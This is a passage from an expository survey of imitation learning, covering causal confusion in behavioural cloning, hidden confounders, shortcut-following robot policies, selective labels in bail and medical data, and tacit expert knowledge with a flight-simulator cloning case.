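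In the invented log, only 20 frames show a pedestrian close ahead with the light off, and the driver brakes in all of them. Network A gets all 20 wrong but loses only 0.3% of its score. On the road, A's failure to brake in this situation keeps the light off, so it keeps making the same error until it hits someone.

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a bigger log and a more capable network should fix the fault even with the dashboard visible. If the learner has the wrong causes, more recordings of the same kind should help little, while covering the dashboard should help at once. The early experiments give some support to both, since some policies that saw the previous action caught up with more demonstrations and others didn't. Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning comes close to the demonstrator on most standard simulated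 tasks after only 25 demonstrations. On a two-legged walker, for example, it scored 5,349 against the demonstrator's 5,496. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

This objection is strong against the early benchmarks but weaker against the worry about logs. The guarantee requires every relevant combination to appear, and a competent driver produces hardly any frames with a pedestrian close ahead and no braking. If a cue and a cause always occur together in the log, a policy that relies on the cue will fit it as well as one that relies on the cause, however long the log gets. Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal diagnosis is correct where a cause was not recorded, but that is a separate problem.

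Their own remedy is to run the learner in a simulator, see which situations it gets into, and give more weight to the demonstrator's entries from those situations. If the learner spends ten times as long as the driver with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, each such entry counts ten times as much. Nobody has to question the demonstrator again. But the method needs an accurate simulator, and the demonstrator must have visited, at least occasionally, every situation the learner reaches.

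Guo, Dong and colleagues describe a problem that they say no amount of data can fix. They add a small correction network to a robot policy that they leave unchanged. When a person takes over the controls, the network learns the difference between the person's action and the one the policy had output. If the policy would have turned a joint 3 degrees and the person turned it 5, the right correction is 2. They prove that showing the network the policy's action makes the task equivalent to cloning the person from scratch, because the network can predict the 5 by itself and subtract the 3. They therefore hide the policy's action from the network. With the full method, a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data.

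The proof is sound but doesn't settle the dispute. With unlimited takeovers, cloning the person from scratch would work well. The harm arises because a small network has to learn to do this from a few examples, which Spencer and colleagues would call a shortage of data.

### Finding out which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to try out the possible causal graphs. Each input either is a cause of the action or isn't, so 30 inputs allow $2^{30}$ graphs, about a billion. The search goes as follows:

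1. Train a single network on the log while hiding a different random set of inputs each time, so that it can act on any subset.
2. Choose a subset, let the network act on it for one run, and record the total score.
3. Estimate from the scores so far how much each input helps or hurts, and use the estimates to choose the next subset.

On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this method found the true causes within tens of runs. But it requires letting bad policies act. One candidate policy for the car ignores pedestrians, and nobody should try it outside a simulator. The method also needs a score for each run, which plain cloning does not, and inputs that correspond to separate things in the world. Scrambling MountainCar's inputs together made the results worse.

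A second version instead asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to reach similar scores. It didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for playing well.

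In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) deliberately vary how each demonstration starts, for instance by changing the position of a cart. An input that actually guides the demonstrator should depend on some part of the starting state that the demonstrator's actions also depend on. The method hides any input that fails this test, and it needs no questions or scores. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a true cause, though it may leave some misleading inputs visible. They tested it on only two simple simulated systems. It cannot repair an existing log, because someone has to control the starting conditions during recording.

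Another approach is to record what the demonstrator was looking at. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned the gaze points into a map of each image and trained the policy to respond most strongly to the parts people had looked at. The eye tracker is needed only during recording. On the Atari games, the method's gain over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's, and in the driving simulator it was 76% larger.

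Using eye tracking to guide a policy works as long as people look at what matters to them and not at irrelevant things, and the researchers acknowledge that even experts get distracted. Eye tracking also records where a person looked but not what they took from it. A clerk may glance at the status field after every click just to check that the software has registered the click. Eye tracking would then direct the policy towards the status field, which it should ignore.

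Demonstrators can also point out what is relevant. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues consider a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot cannot tell from the recordings whether to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl, and some existing methods followed the bowl. With *CIVIL*, demonstrators put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe their actions, for example by saying "pick up the cup". The robot uses the markers and descriptions to filter its camera images during training and needs neither afterwards.

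Marking objects takes extra effort, but in a study with users, total teaching time fell because the robot needed fewer demonstrations. The method assumes that teachers know what they are responding to and can mark it. A teacher can easily mark a cup, but a clerk who refuses a claim because something about it seems off would find it harder to mark the reason.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

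By 2026 much of the evidence on causal confusion came from vision-language-action models. These are robot policies built from a model pretrained on images and text, then trained on demonstrations paired with written instructions. The instruction should determine what the robot does. But if a certain kitchen scene appears in the demonstrations only when the task is to move the bowl, the image alone is enough to predict the movement.

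A short derivation in *APT* (2026) shows how little training then rewards reading the instruction. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, and let $H$ measure uncertainty. Then

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the instruction can improve the prediction of the action. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. If each scene in the log comes with only one instruction, both sides are zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can score as well as one that uses it. Consistent with this, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that leading policies kept high success rates on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, without the instructions. LIBERO was also one of two benchmarks that failed several checks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*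 (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an audit that tested, among other things, whether policies could succeed through shortcuts.

Making cues conflict shows which one a policy relies on. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, with a blue towel in the background of the purple demonstrations only. One policy succeeded in every trial that used the combinations of instruction and scene from training. When the instruction and scene conflicted, it followed the scene every time. A second policy, built on a different image-and-text model, followed the scene in only 27.5% of such trials. Because both policies were trained on the same demonstrations, the difference must have come from the models themselves.

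Their remedy resembles Wen and colleagues'. They train a small network to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and train the policy to change those features so that the network fails. This makes the instruction the more dependable signal. After this training, the first policy followed the instruction in every crossed trial. The method is less reliable on other models. In a simulated test with the model π0.5, success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%, and the policy from one of three training runs still followed the misleading cue about 90% of the time.

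Some policies use the instruction but still reach for the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of six policies almost always reached for the place where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials, or 29 by a stricter count. The instruction affects this model's movement by two routes, one that passes through the image and one that bypasses it. Blocking the route through the image cut successful reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. So the model could locate the object, but it usually reached for the place it had memorised for that object's name. In the original scenes, the model still succeeded in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, which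 is why ordinary testing had not revealed the conflict between the routes.

These robots do respond to some changes in their instructions. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and another leading model hardly reacted to rephrased instructions or to mentions of objects that weren't there, but reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words about direction. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined 381 trials of π0.5 with altered tasks. The robot carried out a movement it had learned in training in 69% of them, often smoothly, and its behaviour broke down in only 4%.

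Chen and colleagues also tested whether more data helps, which bears on the dispute about the diagnosis. More demonstrations of the same kind helped little. Even with all of the original demonstrations, success on tasks that required a different movement stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar ones. They then separated the cue from the cause by recording demonstrations in which the same instruction called for different movements because the objects stood in different places. With 400 demonstrations for each policy, these new examples and training that paired the contrasting ones raised a real robot arm's success at unfamiliar positions from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. Spencer and colleagues could call that better coverage and de Haan and colleagues could call it intervention, but either way somebody had to arrange the scenes deliberately. The contrast must also be visible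 to the robot. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the pictures looking much alike, and success on the familiar tasks dropped from 94% to 24%.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that AMP1, which controls robots without any demonstrations, had the highest success rate on a set of 120 tasks and varied the least between vague, default and specific wordings. This suggests that much of the trouble with instructions comes from the demonstrations. Probably not all of it does, since *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, used without any robot training, also completed tasks more often than it followed every detail of the instruction.

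## What if the human acted on information that was not recorded?

Sometimes the log doesn't contain the true reason for an action. Suppose the refund clerk receives a run of requests that look identical on the screen. The shop's rule is to pay only when a customer has proved that the item arrived damaged, and half of these customers have done so in phone calls that the shop doesn't log. The clerk correctly approves those requests and refuses the rest.

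A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affected both the recorded action and either the outcome or another recorded variable. The phone call is a hidden confounder because it determined both what the clerk clicked and whether a refund was right.

Half the entries for this screen are approvals, so the clone that fits them best approves at random half the time. If a policy approves with probability $p$, its chance of being right is

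$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12.$$

Out of 100 requests, the clone pays 25 of the 50 customers who proved damage and 25 of the 50 who didn't. Its approval rate matches the clerk's, so a manager comparing monthly totals wouldn't notice a problem. Since $p$ cancels out, no policy based only on the screen can do better. Ten million more entries would only make the estimate of the approval rate more precise. The positive results about longer logs don't apply, because the clerk's policy isn't among those the learner can represent.

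With a prediction score of 50%, the developer would at least suspect that something is missing from the log. But a clerk who tossed a coin for each request would produce the same log, so the developer couldn't tell whether the clerk acted on unrecorded information or chose at random.

The log also gives the learner no example of how to respond sensibly when the answer is unknown. A colleague who had missed the calls would escalate the request or ring the customer, but the clerk always knew the answer and did neither.

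### When a learner can do without the missing information

A learner can sometimes match a demonstrator who acted on unrecorded information, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The log contains the cars' positions and speeds, $Z$, and the demonstrator's acceleration, $X$. It omits the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the demonstrator also watches but the drone can't see, and how well the demonstrator drives, $Y$.

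To apply their criterion, draw the causal graph and delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining connection between action and outcome then comes from something other than the action's own effect. Imitation is possible if, and only if, the learner can observe some set of variables $\mathbf{Z}$ that accounts for all of that connection:

$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \quad \text{in the graph without arrows out of } X$$

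The symbol $\perp$ means the two variables are independent once $\mathbf{Z}$ is known. When the condition holds, cloning the action from $\mathbf{Z}$ alone matches the demonstrator's average performance.

The motorway graph fails because the tail light affects both the driver's acceleration and whether that acceleration was wise. Positions and speeds don't block the resulting route, $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$. In a version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1, while a perfect clone averages 0.5. The phone call creates the same route in the refund graph.

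If we remove the arrow from $L$ to $Y$, the driver still reacts to the light, but only positions and speeds determine which acceleration is best. The condition then holds, with $\mathbf{Z}$ as the positions and speeds. The clone will ease off as often as the driver but at different moments, and on average it will perform just as well.

A learner can also do without a hidden factor if the log records what caused that factor. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns in a recording that has no sound. If the horns depend only on what the surrounding cars are doing, and the cameras cover all of those cars, the pictures contain everything the driver learned from the horns. Without the side cameras, the best possible score in the example drops from 1 to 0.5. Similarly, a logged photograph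 of the broken kettle could replace the phone call, as long as the customers who phoned are the ones who sent photographs.

Switching from behavioural cloning to inverse reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for both methods assume the learner observes what the expert observed.

The criterion needs a causal graph, which can't be worked out from the log alone. Somebody has to know that customers phone the shop and that the clerk listens. The criterion is also conservative, since it is met only if imitation works for every set of probabilities that fits the graph. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual frequencies in a log sometimes make imitation possible even when the graph alone doesn't guarantee it.

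### Several actions in a row

When a task involves more than one action, a hidden factor that influenced an early action can cause the learner to get a later one wrong. Kumor and colleagues construct a case like a game with two coins, A and B, which the learner can't see. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

1. The demonstrator sees coin A and enters its value.
2. The screen shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.
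3. The demonstrator enters the number on the screen.
4. The run succeeds if the two entries and coin B add up to an even number.

The demonstrator always succeeds. The learner can copy the second entry perfectly, but it has to guess the first, so it succeeds half the time whatever it does next. An older test for sequences of decisions would have passed this case.

Their own criterion works backwards from the last action. At each step, they alter the graph so that the learner performs every later action, using only the inputs it has. An action passes if it meets the one-action condition in this altered graph, or if it no longer affects the outcome. They prove that imitation is possible exactly when every action passes.

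The second way of passing matters in practice because later steps can cancel earlier mistakes. Suppose the clerk files each request as "likely" or "unlikely" based on an unrecorded phone call, and a logged warehouse inspection later determines whether the customer gets a refund. A learner will file many requests wrongly, but if its final decision uses only the inspection, the customer still gets the right answer.

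*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied an approximate version of this criterion to much longer tasks. In one, an expert steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has a compass instead, and hidden gusts of wind disturb both the compass and the robot. In the log, the compass might point east whenever the expert turns right, because an eastward gust causes both. A policy that relies on this correlation steers the robot into walls once the wind changes. The criterion leads the learner to ignore the compass and use the robot's position, speed and joint angles.

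Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal. The two new methods, which also practise in the simulator, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. Plain cloning with the compass removed reached 88.9% of the expert's rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% in an even longer task with a humanoid robot. Small errors accumulated until the clone drifted off the recorded paths, so dealing with a hidden confounder doesn't protect a clone from covariate shift. The researchers knew the causal graph because they had designed the disturbances, but a company with a log of office work would have to guess it.

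### When the hidden factor changes after deployment

So far the unrecorded factor has been as common after deployment as it was in the log. Suppose instead that 30% of customers phoned while the shop was recording. The clone approves 30% of requests at random and is right in $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7$, or 58%, of cases. Then the shop changes courier, more kettles arrive broken and 70% of customers phone. The clone still approves 30% of requests, so it is now right in 42% of cases. The screens look the same, so a learner that stops at unfamiliar screens would carry on.

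The shop might respond by connecting the phone system to the agent, so that from now on it knows who has called. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study this situation, where the factor is missing from the log but visible to the learner afterwards. The old log may still be useless. A 30% approval rate fits at least two histories:

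- 30% of customers phoned, and the clerk approved those who had.
- 70% of customers phoned, and the clerk approved those who had *not*, because the phone team had already sent the callers a replacement.

If the shop knows that 30% phoned, it can rule out the second history. Otherwise, the learner can't tell whether a call is a reason to approve or to refuse, and if it picks the wrong one, it will get every request wrong.

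Sometimes the hidden factor doesn't influence how situations develop and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that in this case, without further information about the goal or about how common each value was in the log, there are always two expert policies that can't be told apart from the log alone. Each can be the best policy for one goal and the worst possible for another. The researchers call this result catastrophic imitation.

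Knowing that nothing has changed rules out some explanations but may leave more than one. If exactly half of customers phoned, the log fits both approving only the callers and approving only everyone else. Researchers would need another source of information to choose between them.

The problem disappears if the hidden factor doesn't affect how good an action is and every value of it that the learner encounters also occurred during recording. The problem is also easier when the factor leaves traces in later events, for instance if customers who phoned usually upload a photograph within the hour. A reward signal, which scores the learner's own actions, helps most. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a learner with such a signal can reach the best policy despite the shift, and can still use the log by reweighting the recorded runs to resemble current conditions. But many developers use demonstrations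 because they have no such signal.

### Working out what the demonstrator knew

How to treat a hidden factor depends on whether the demonstrator knew about it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates this with airline fares. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and big events, neither of which appears in the log. Fares also move with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. A good imitator would take account of the season, as the experts did, but would not treat a jump in costs as part of their strategy.

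Past behaviour can reveal what the demonstrator knew. If an airline has charged high margins for three weeks, it is probably peak season. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have read the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. Anyone reading the log could infer the ice from the slow driving. But a cloned policy may treat its own speed as the same kind of evidence, and act as if there were no ice because it is going fast. Researchers call this a causal delusion.

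Vuorio and colleagues demonstrate the problem with five slot machines. One pays out three quarters of the time and the others a quarter of the time. The expert knows which machine is the good one and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The clone, which learned from the expert's log, doesn't know, so its first choice is random. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The chance that machine 3 is the good one should now fall from 20% to about 8%. The clone instead raises it to 33%, because in the log the expert's choice of a machine was strong evidence that it was good. The clone therefore tends to repeat its first choice even after losing.

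The remedy is to learn only from how the world responded:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1, \theta) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2, \theta) \times \cdots$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden factor, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The clone's mistake amounts to multiplying in the probabilities that the expert would have chosen the past actions, even though the expert didn't choose them. The mistake does little damage if the world's responses are informative enough. It is worst when the expert is very consistent and the responses are noisy.

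Vuorio and colleagues prove that a learner can find the corrected policy from demonstrations alone, but only with infinitely many, infinitely long runs in which the hidden factor stays fixed and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. Their practical method lets the learner explore the environment to learn how it responds, then uses this to infer what the expert knew in each recorded run. Asking the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches, as in DAgger, also works.

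None of this helps the refund clone. Someone reading the log afterwards can infer the phone call from the clerk's first click, but the clone has to make that click itself, and nothing recorded before then indicates whether the customer phoned.

### Disturbances that nobody saw

Operating costs cause a different error. Suppose high fuel costs push up this week's fare, which reduces sales. Next week costs are still high, so the fare is high again. In the log, high fares follow poor sales, so a clone may learn to raise fares when sales are poor, although no expert decided to do that.

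Economists have long used instrumental variables to separate the effect of a cause from that of a hidden factor like this. An instrument is a recorded variable that shifts the supposed cause, is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects the result only through that cause. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of estimating how fares affect ticket sales. Fares and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive analysis could suggest that higher fares attract customers. Fuel prices change fares but not people's wish to travel, so the changes in sales that follow changes in fuel prices show the effect of fares.

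In imitation, the thing to estimate is how the observed situation affects the expert's decision, and a log seldom has a ready-made instrument for that. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the record. They assume that each recorded action is the expert's intended action plus a disturbance that averages zero:

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t$ is what only the expert knew and $\varepsilon_t$ is what nobody knew. They also assume that disturbances $k$ or more steps apart are unrelated. The history up to $k$ steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, then has no connection with the current disturbance, but it still helps to predict the current situation. The learner looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

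$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0.$$

Across cases with the same older history, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action, and the disturbances cancel out in that average. In practice, one model learns to generate recent events from the older history, and the policy then trains on its output. The history also contains evidence about the season, so the method handles both kinds of hidden factor.

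Tests of the new method used simulated fares and three simulated robots, with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each. On the fares task, plain cloning earned little more than a random policy, and giving the clone the full history hardly helped. The new method came closest to the expert. When disturbances lasted up to 20 steps, it did about as well as a method that doesn't try to infer the season, because history that old contained little information about current demand.

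The assumptions suit wind and fuel prices better than office work. A disturbance can add £10 to a fare, but there is no similar way to add one to a click on "approve". Shao and colleagues say their method is not suitable for much of healthcare, where hidden factors typically don't act by simple addition. Developers also generally can't verify $k$ from data.

### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

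Training on how each decision turned out, instead of on the decisions themselves, can run into the same problems, because unrecorded information also affects which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose the shop's warehouse inspects every kettle returned after an approved refund. The clerk approved only customers who had proved damage, so every kettle the warehouse inspects is broken. A model trained on the inspections would learn that all claims are genuine and approve every one, and it would be right only half the time.

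*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to explain this problem. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may have jailed some defendants because of something that is not in the file, such as how they behaved in court, so the released defendants could have been more likely to return than jailed defendants with the same file.

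In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants who came before a judge in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used the charge, criminal record and age of released defendants to train a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Selective labels (the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants) can't explain the 56.3%, because it was observed among defendants who were released.

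Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. The researchers used this to compare the model with the judges. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges and used the model's predictions to choose more of them to jail, riskiest first, until the number jailed matched that of a stricter judge. Then they compared the results. This comparison needs no missing outcomes, because it only moves people from release to jail. The stricter judges had jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

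In a broader simulation, the model reduced crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less certain because the simulated policy releases some defendants whom the judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those defendants would have done if released.

In the same study, a second model, trained only to copy the judges' release decisions, ranked defendants better than the judges did. Unlike the phone call, the unrecorded things that swayed the judges, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have been mostly noise. If so, a clone makes better decisions without them. A developer who has only the decisions can't tell whether the missing information was useful or noise.

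Medical records have the same gaps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that after a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

In diagnosis, selective testing can even reverse a prediction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that look for blocked heart arteries in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blockage with an invasive test, but they test only some patients. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the test only if something else has alarmed the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can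 therefore be a sign of disease.

The testing rules in their simulation show how strong this can be. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of the disease that never shows on an ECG. The share of patients with any form of the disease is then:

| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanest ECG | 43% | 7% |
| Most alarming ECG | 41.5% | 41.5% |

A model trained on the tested patients would rate a patient with the most normal ECG as at slightly higher risk than a patient with the most alarming one. That ranking is badly wrong for the untested patients, for whom a warning would be most useful.

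Real ECGs gave a similar result. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had the invasive test, and measured the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 for tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 for untested ones. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so for them the researchers counted deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days instead. This change of measure probably isn't the main reason for the drop, since models trained only on forms of the disease that show up on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same measure. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

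Recorded diagnoses have a milder version of the problem, because they exist only where a doctor noticed the illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. When each model was used to select 10% of people for testing, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of poor kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia. For anaemia, finding one case took 15 tests with the diagnosis-trained model, 11 with the measurement-trained one and 33 with random testing. Training on diagnoses was therefore much better than testing at random, but the models partly learned which patients doctors tend to diagnose.

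## Can skill that people cannot put into words be learned from records?

The refund clerk could have explained about the phone calls if the manager had asked. Other knowledge is tacit, which means that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how.

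A log seems like a good way to capture skill that people cannot explain, because the demonstrator only has to do the task. How well this works depends on why the knowledge has not been put into words.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it is a secret or because they assume everyone knows it. The clerks at the shop may all know that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that much knowledge stays unwritten because recording it takes more effort than it seems worth. Researchers publish the experiments that worked, and doctors write down the diagnosis but not the ones they rejected. A log can capture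 this kind of knowledge without anyone realising that it matters. If the log names the courier and includes enough of its parcels, a learner can pick up the extra day that the clerks allow. Liu and colleagues warn that it will also pick up bad habits, because an outdated workaround looks like good judgement in the record.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Collins thought that physics could in principle explain bicycle riding completely, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. A computer may be fast enough, and it could plausibly learn the skill from a log of what the rider sensed and did. Recording that log would require instruments on the bicycle, because a video shows the bicycle leaning but not how hard the rider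 pushes on the handlebars.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which depends on what local drivers and cyclists expect of each other. At the refund desk, it might be knowing how much benefit of the doubt a regular customer deserves. A log can hold thousands of such judgements, and a learner may copy the pattern without anyone stating it. But the log cannot show how the group's expectations change after recording ends.

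### What experts leave out

Part of the case for logs is that asking people works badly. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In separate interviews, the experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questioning.

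A video of the operation would contain most of the missing actions, because the surgeon has to perform them. It would help less with the missing decisions, because it would show only the option the surgeon took. A learner would need recordings of many patients to work out when surgeons choose differently, and the relevant differences between the patients would have to be visible in the recordings.

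Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared what experts said about their work with what a model could extract from it. In earlier research, interviewers had asked four expert maths tutors how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 tutoring exchanges that included replies from novices and experts, and asked it to write its own guide. People who had never tutored maths then replied to pupils' mistakes, using either one of the guides or no guide.

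Without a guide, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the guide from the interviews, the gap was 0.43 points, and with the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the exchanges, there was no measurable gap. The clearest improvement was in how caring the replies were. The interview guide includes encouragement only as one option among many, while GPT-4o's guide has separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending on a positive note.

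This is decent evidence that records can contain useful knowledge that experts leave out, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and it rated its own replies, written with its own guide, above those of the experts, so a high score doesn't mean that a reply captures what the experts know. Second, GPT-4o also included steps about encouragement in a guide it wrote without seeing any exchanges, and that guide helped novices no more than the one from the interviews. The exchanges did add something, but the missing step about encouragement can't fully explain the improvement.

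The economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that programmers cannot automate a task in the ordinary way if nobody can state its rules, and that this had protected many jobs that rely on judgement and common sense. Machine learning avoids this obstacle by inferring rules from examples of the task done well. Autor was unsure how far this would go, and thought that such programs might be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Language models have since learned a great deal that nobody wrote down as rules, including grammar and tone. The worry about exceptions still applies to logs of work, where the cases that need the most judgement are often the rarest.

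### Copying pilots in a flight simulator

Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and two colleagues tried this approach in 1992, more than twenty years before Autor wrote, to reproduce how people controlled an aircraft in a flight simulator. Skilled operators act too quickly and automatically to explain each movement, so the researchers derived the control rules from logs of the flights instead of asking for them.

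*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment in which three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, taking off, making two turns and landing. Each time a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action along with the aircraft's position, speed and angles, which gave about 90,000 entries. A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's entries into decision trees, which are branching series of if-then tests. The researchers divided the route into seven stages and trained a separate tree for each of four controls in each stage, so each pilot's clone had 28 trees.

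The researchers also had to guess what the pilots were responding to. People take at least a second to react to something sudden, and pilots often act on where they expect the aircraft to be. The researchers therefore paired each action with the aircraft's state some time earlier, and built a similar delay into the clone.

One of the resulting rules shows why asking the pilot might have failed. During take-off, the clone pulls back hard on the stick until the nose is 4 degrees up. Because of the delay, the nose keeps rising to about 11 degrees, which is close to what the pilot usually reached. If asked, the pilot would probably have said 11 degrees, and a program with the same delay that pulled back until the nose reached 11 degrees would have overshot.

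The clones flew the whole route and landed. They flew very smoothly, because C4.5 had pruned away many of the pilots' slips and corrections. In later work, an autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter likewise kept tighter control than the person whose flights it had learned from.

These results bear on a dispute about why tacit knowledge is tacit. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* rejects Collins's explanation and argues that separate if-then rules can never capture a skill made up of continuously changing relationships. It cites the decades engineers spent trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules. But the clones landed the aircraft using trees that consisted entirely of if-then rules with a few settings for each control, although the researchers also averaged the outputs so that the controls moved smoothly. For this narrow task, at least,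 the hard part seems to have been getting the pilots to put the rules into words.

The clones were fragile, however. Bain and Sammut report that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its log. Recording flights with disturbances helped only somewhat. They attribute the fragility to the clone having no representation of goals. It had a rule for pulling back on the stick, but nothing linked that action to gaining height, so it couldn't search for another way to gain height when pulling back didn't work.

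Even the goals the system had for each stage came from the researchers rather than the log. They gave the pilots the flight plan, divided the data into the plan's seven stages and wrote the code that switched the clone from one stage to the next. The clones learned from the log how the pilots flew each stage.

Stirling's later method, CHURPS, went back to asking experts but gave them an easier task, rating from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal, such as altitude. A program used these ratings to work out plans, including plans for when a control fails, and C4.5 compressed the plans into quick rules. The method controlled the same simulated aircraft and a simulated steel mill. Experts who cannot state their moment-to-moment rules may still be able to say what each control is for, which is the knowledge the clones lacked.

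### Judgements that written criteria miss

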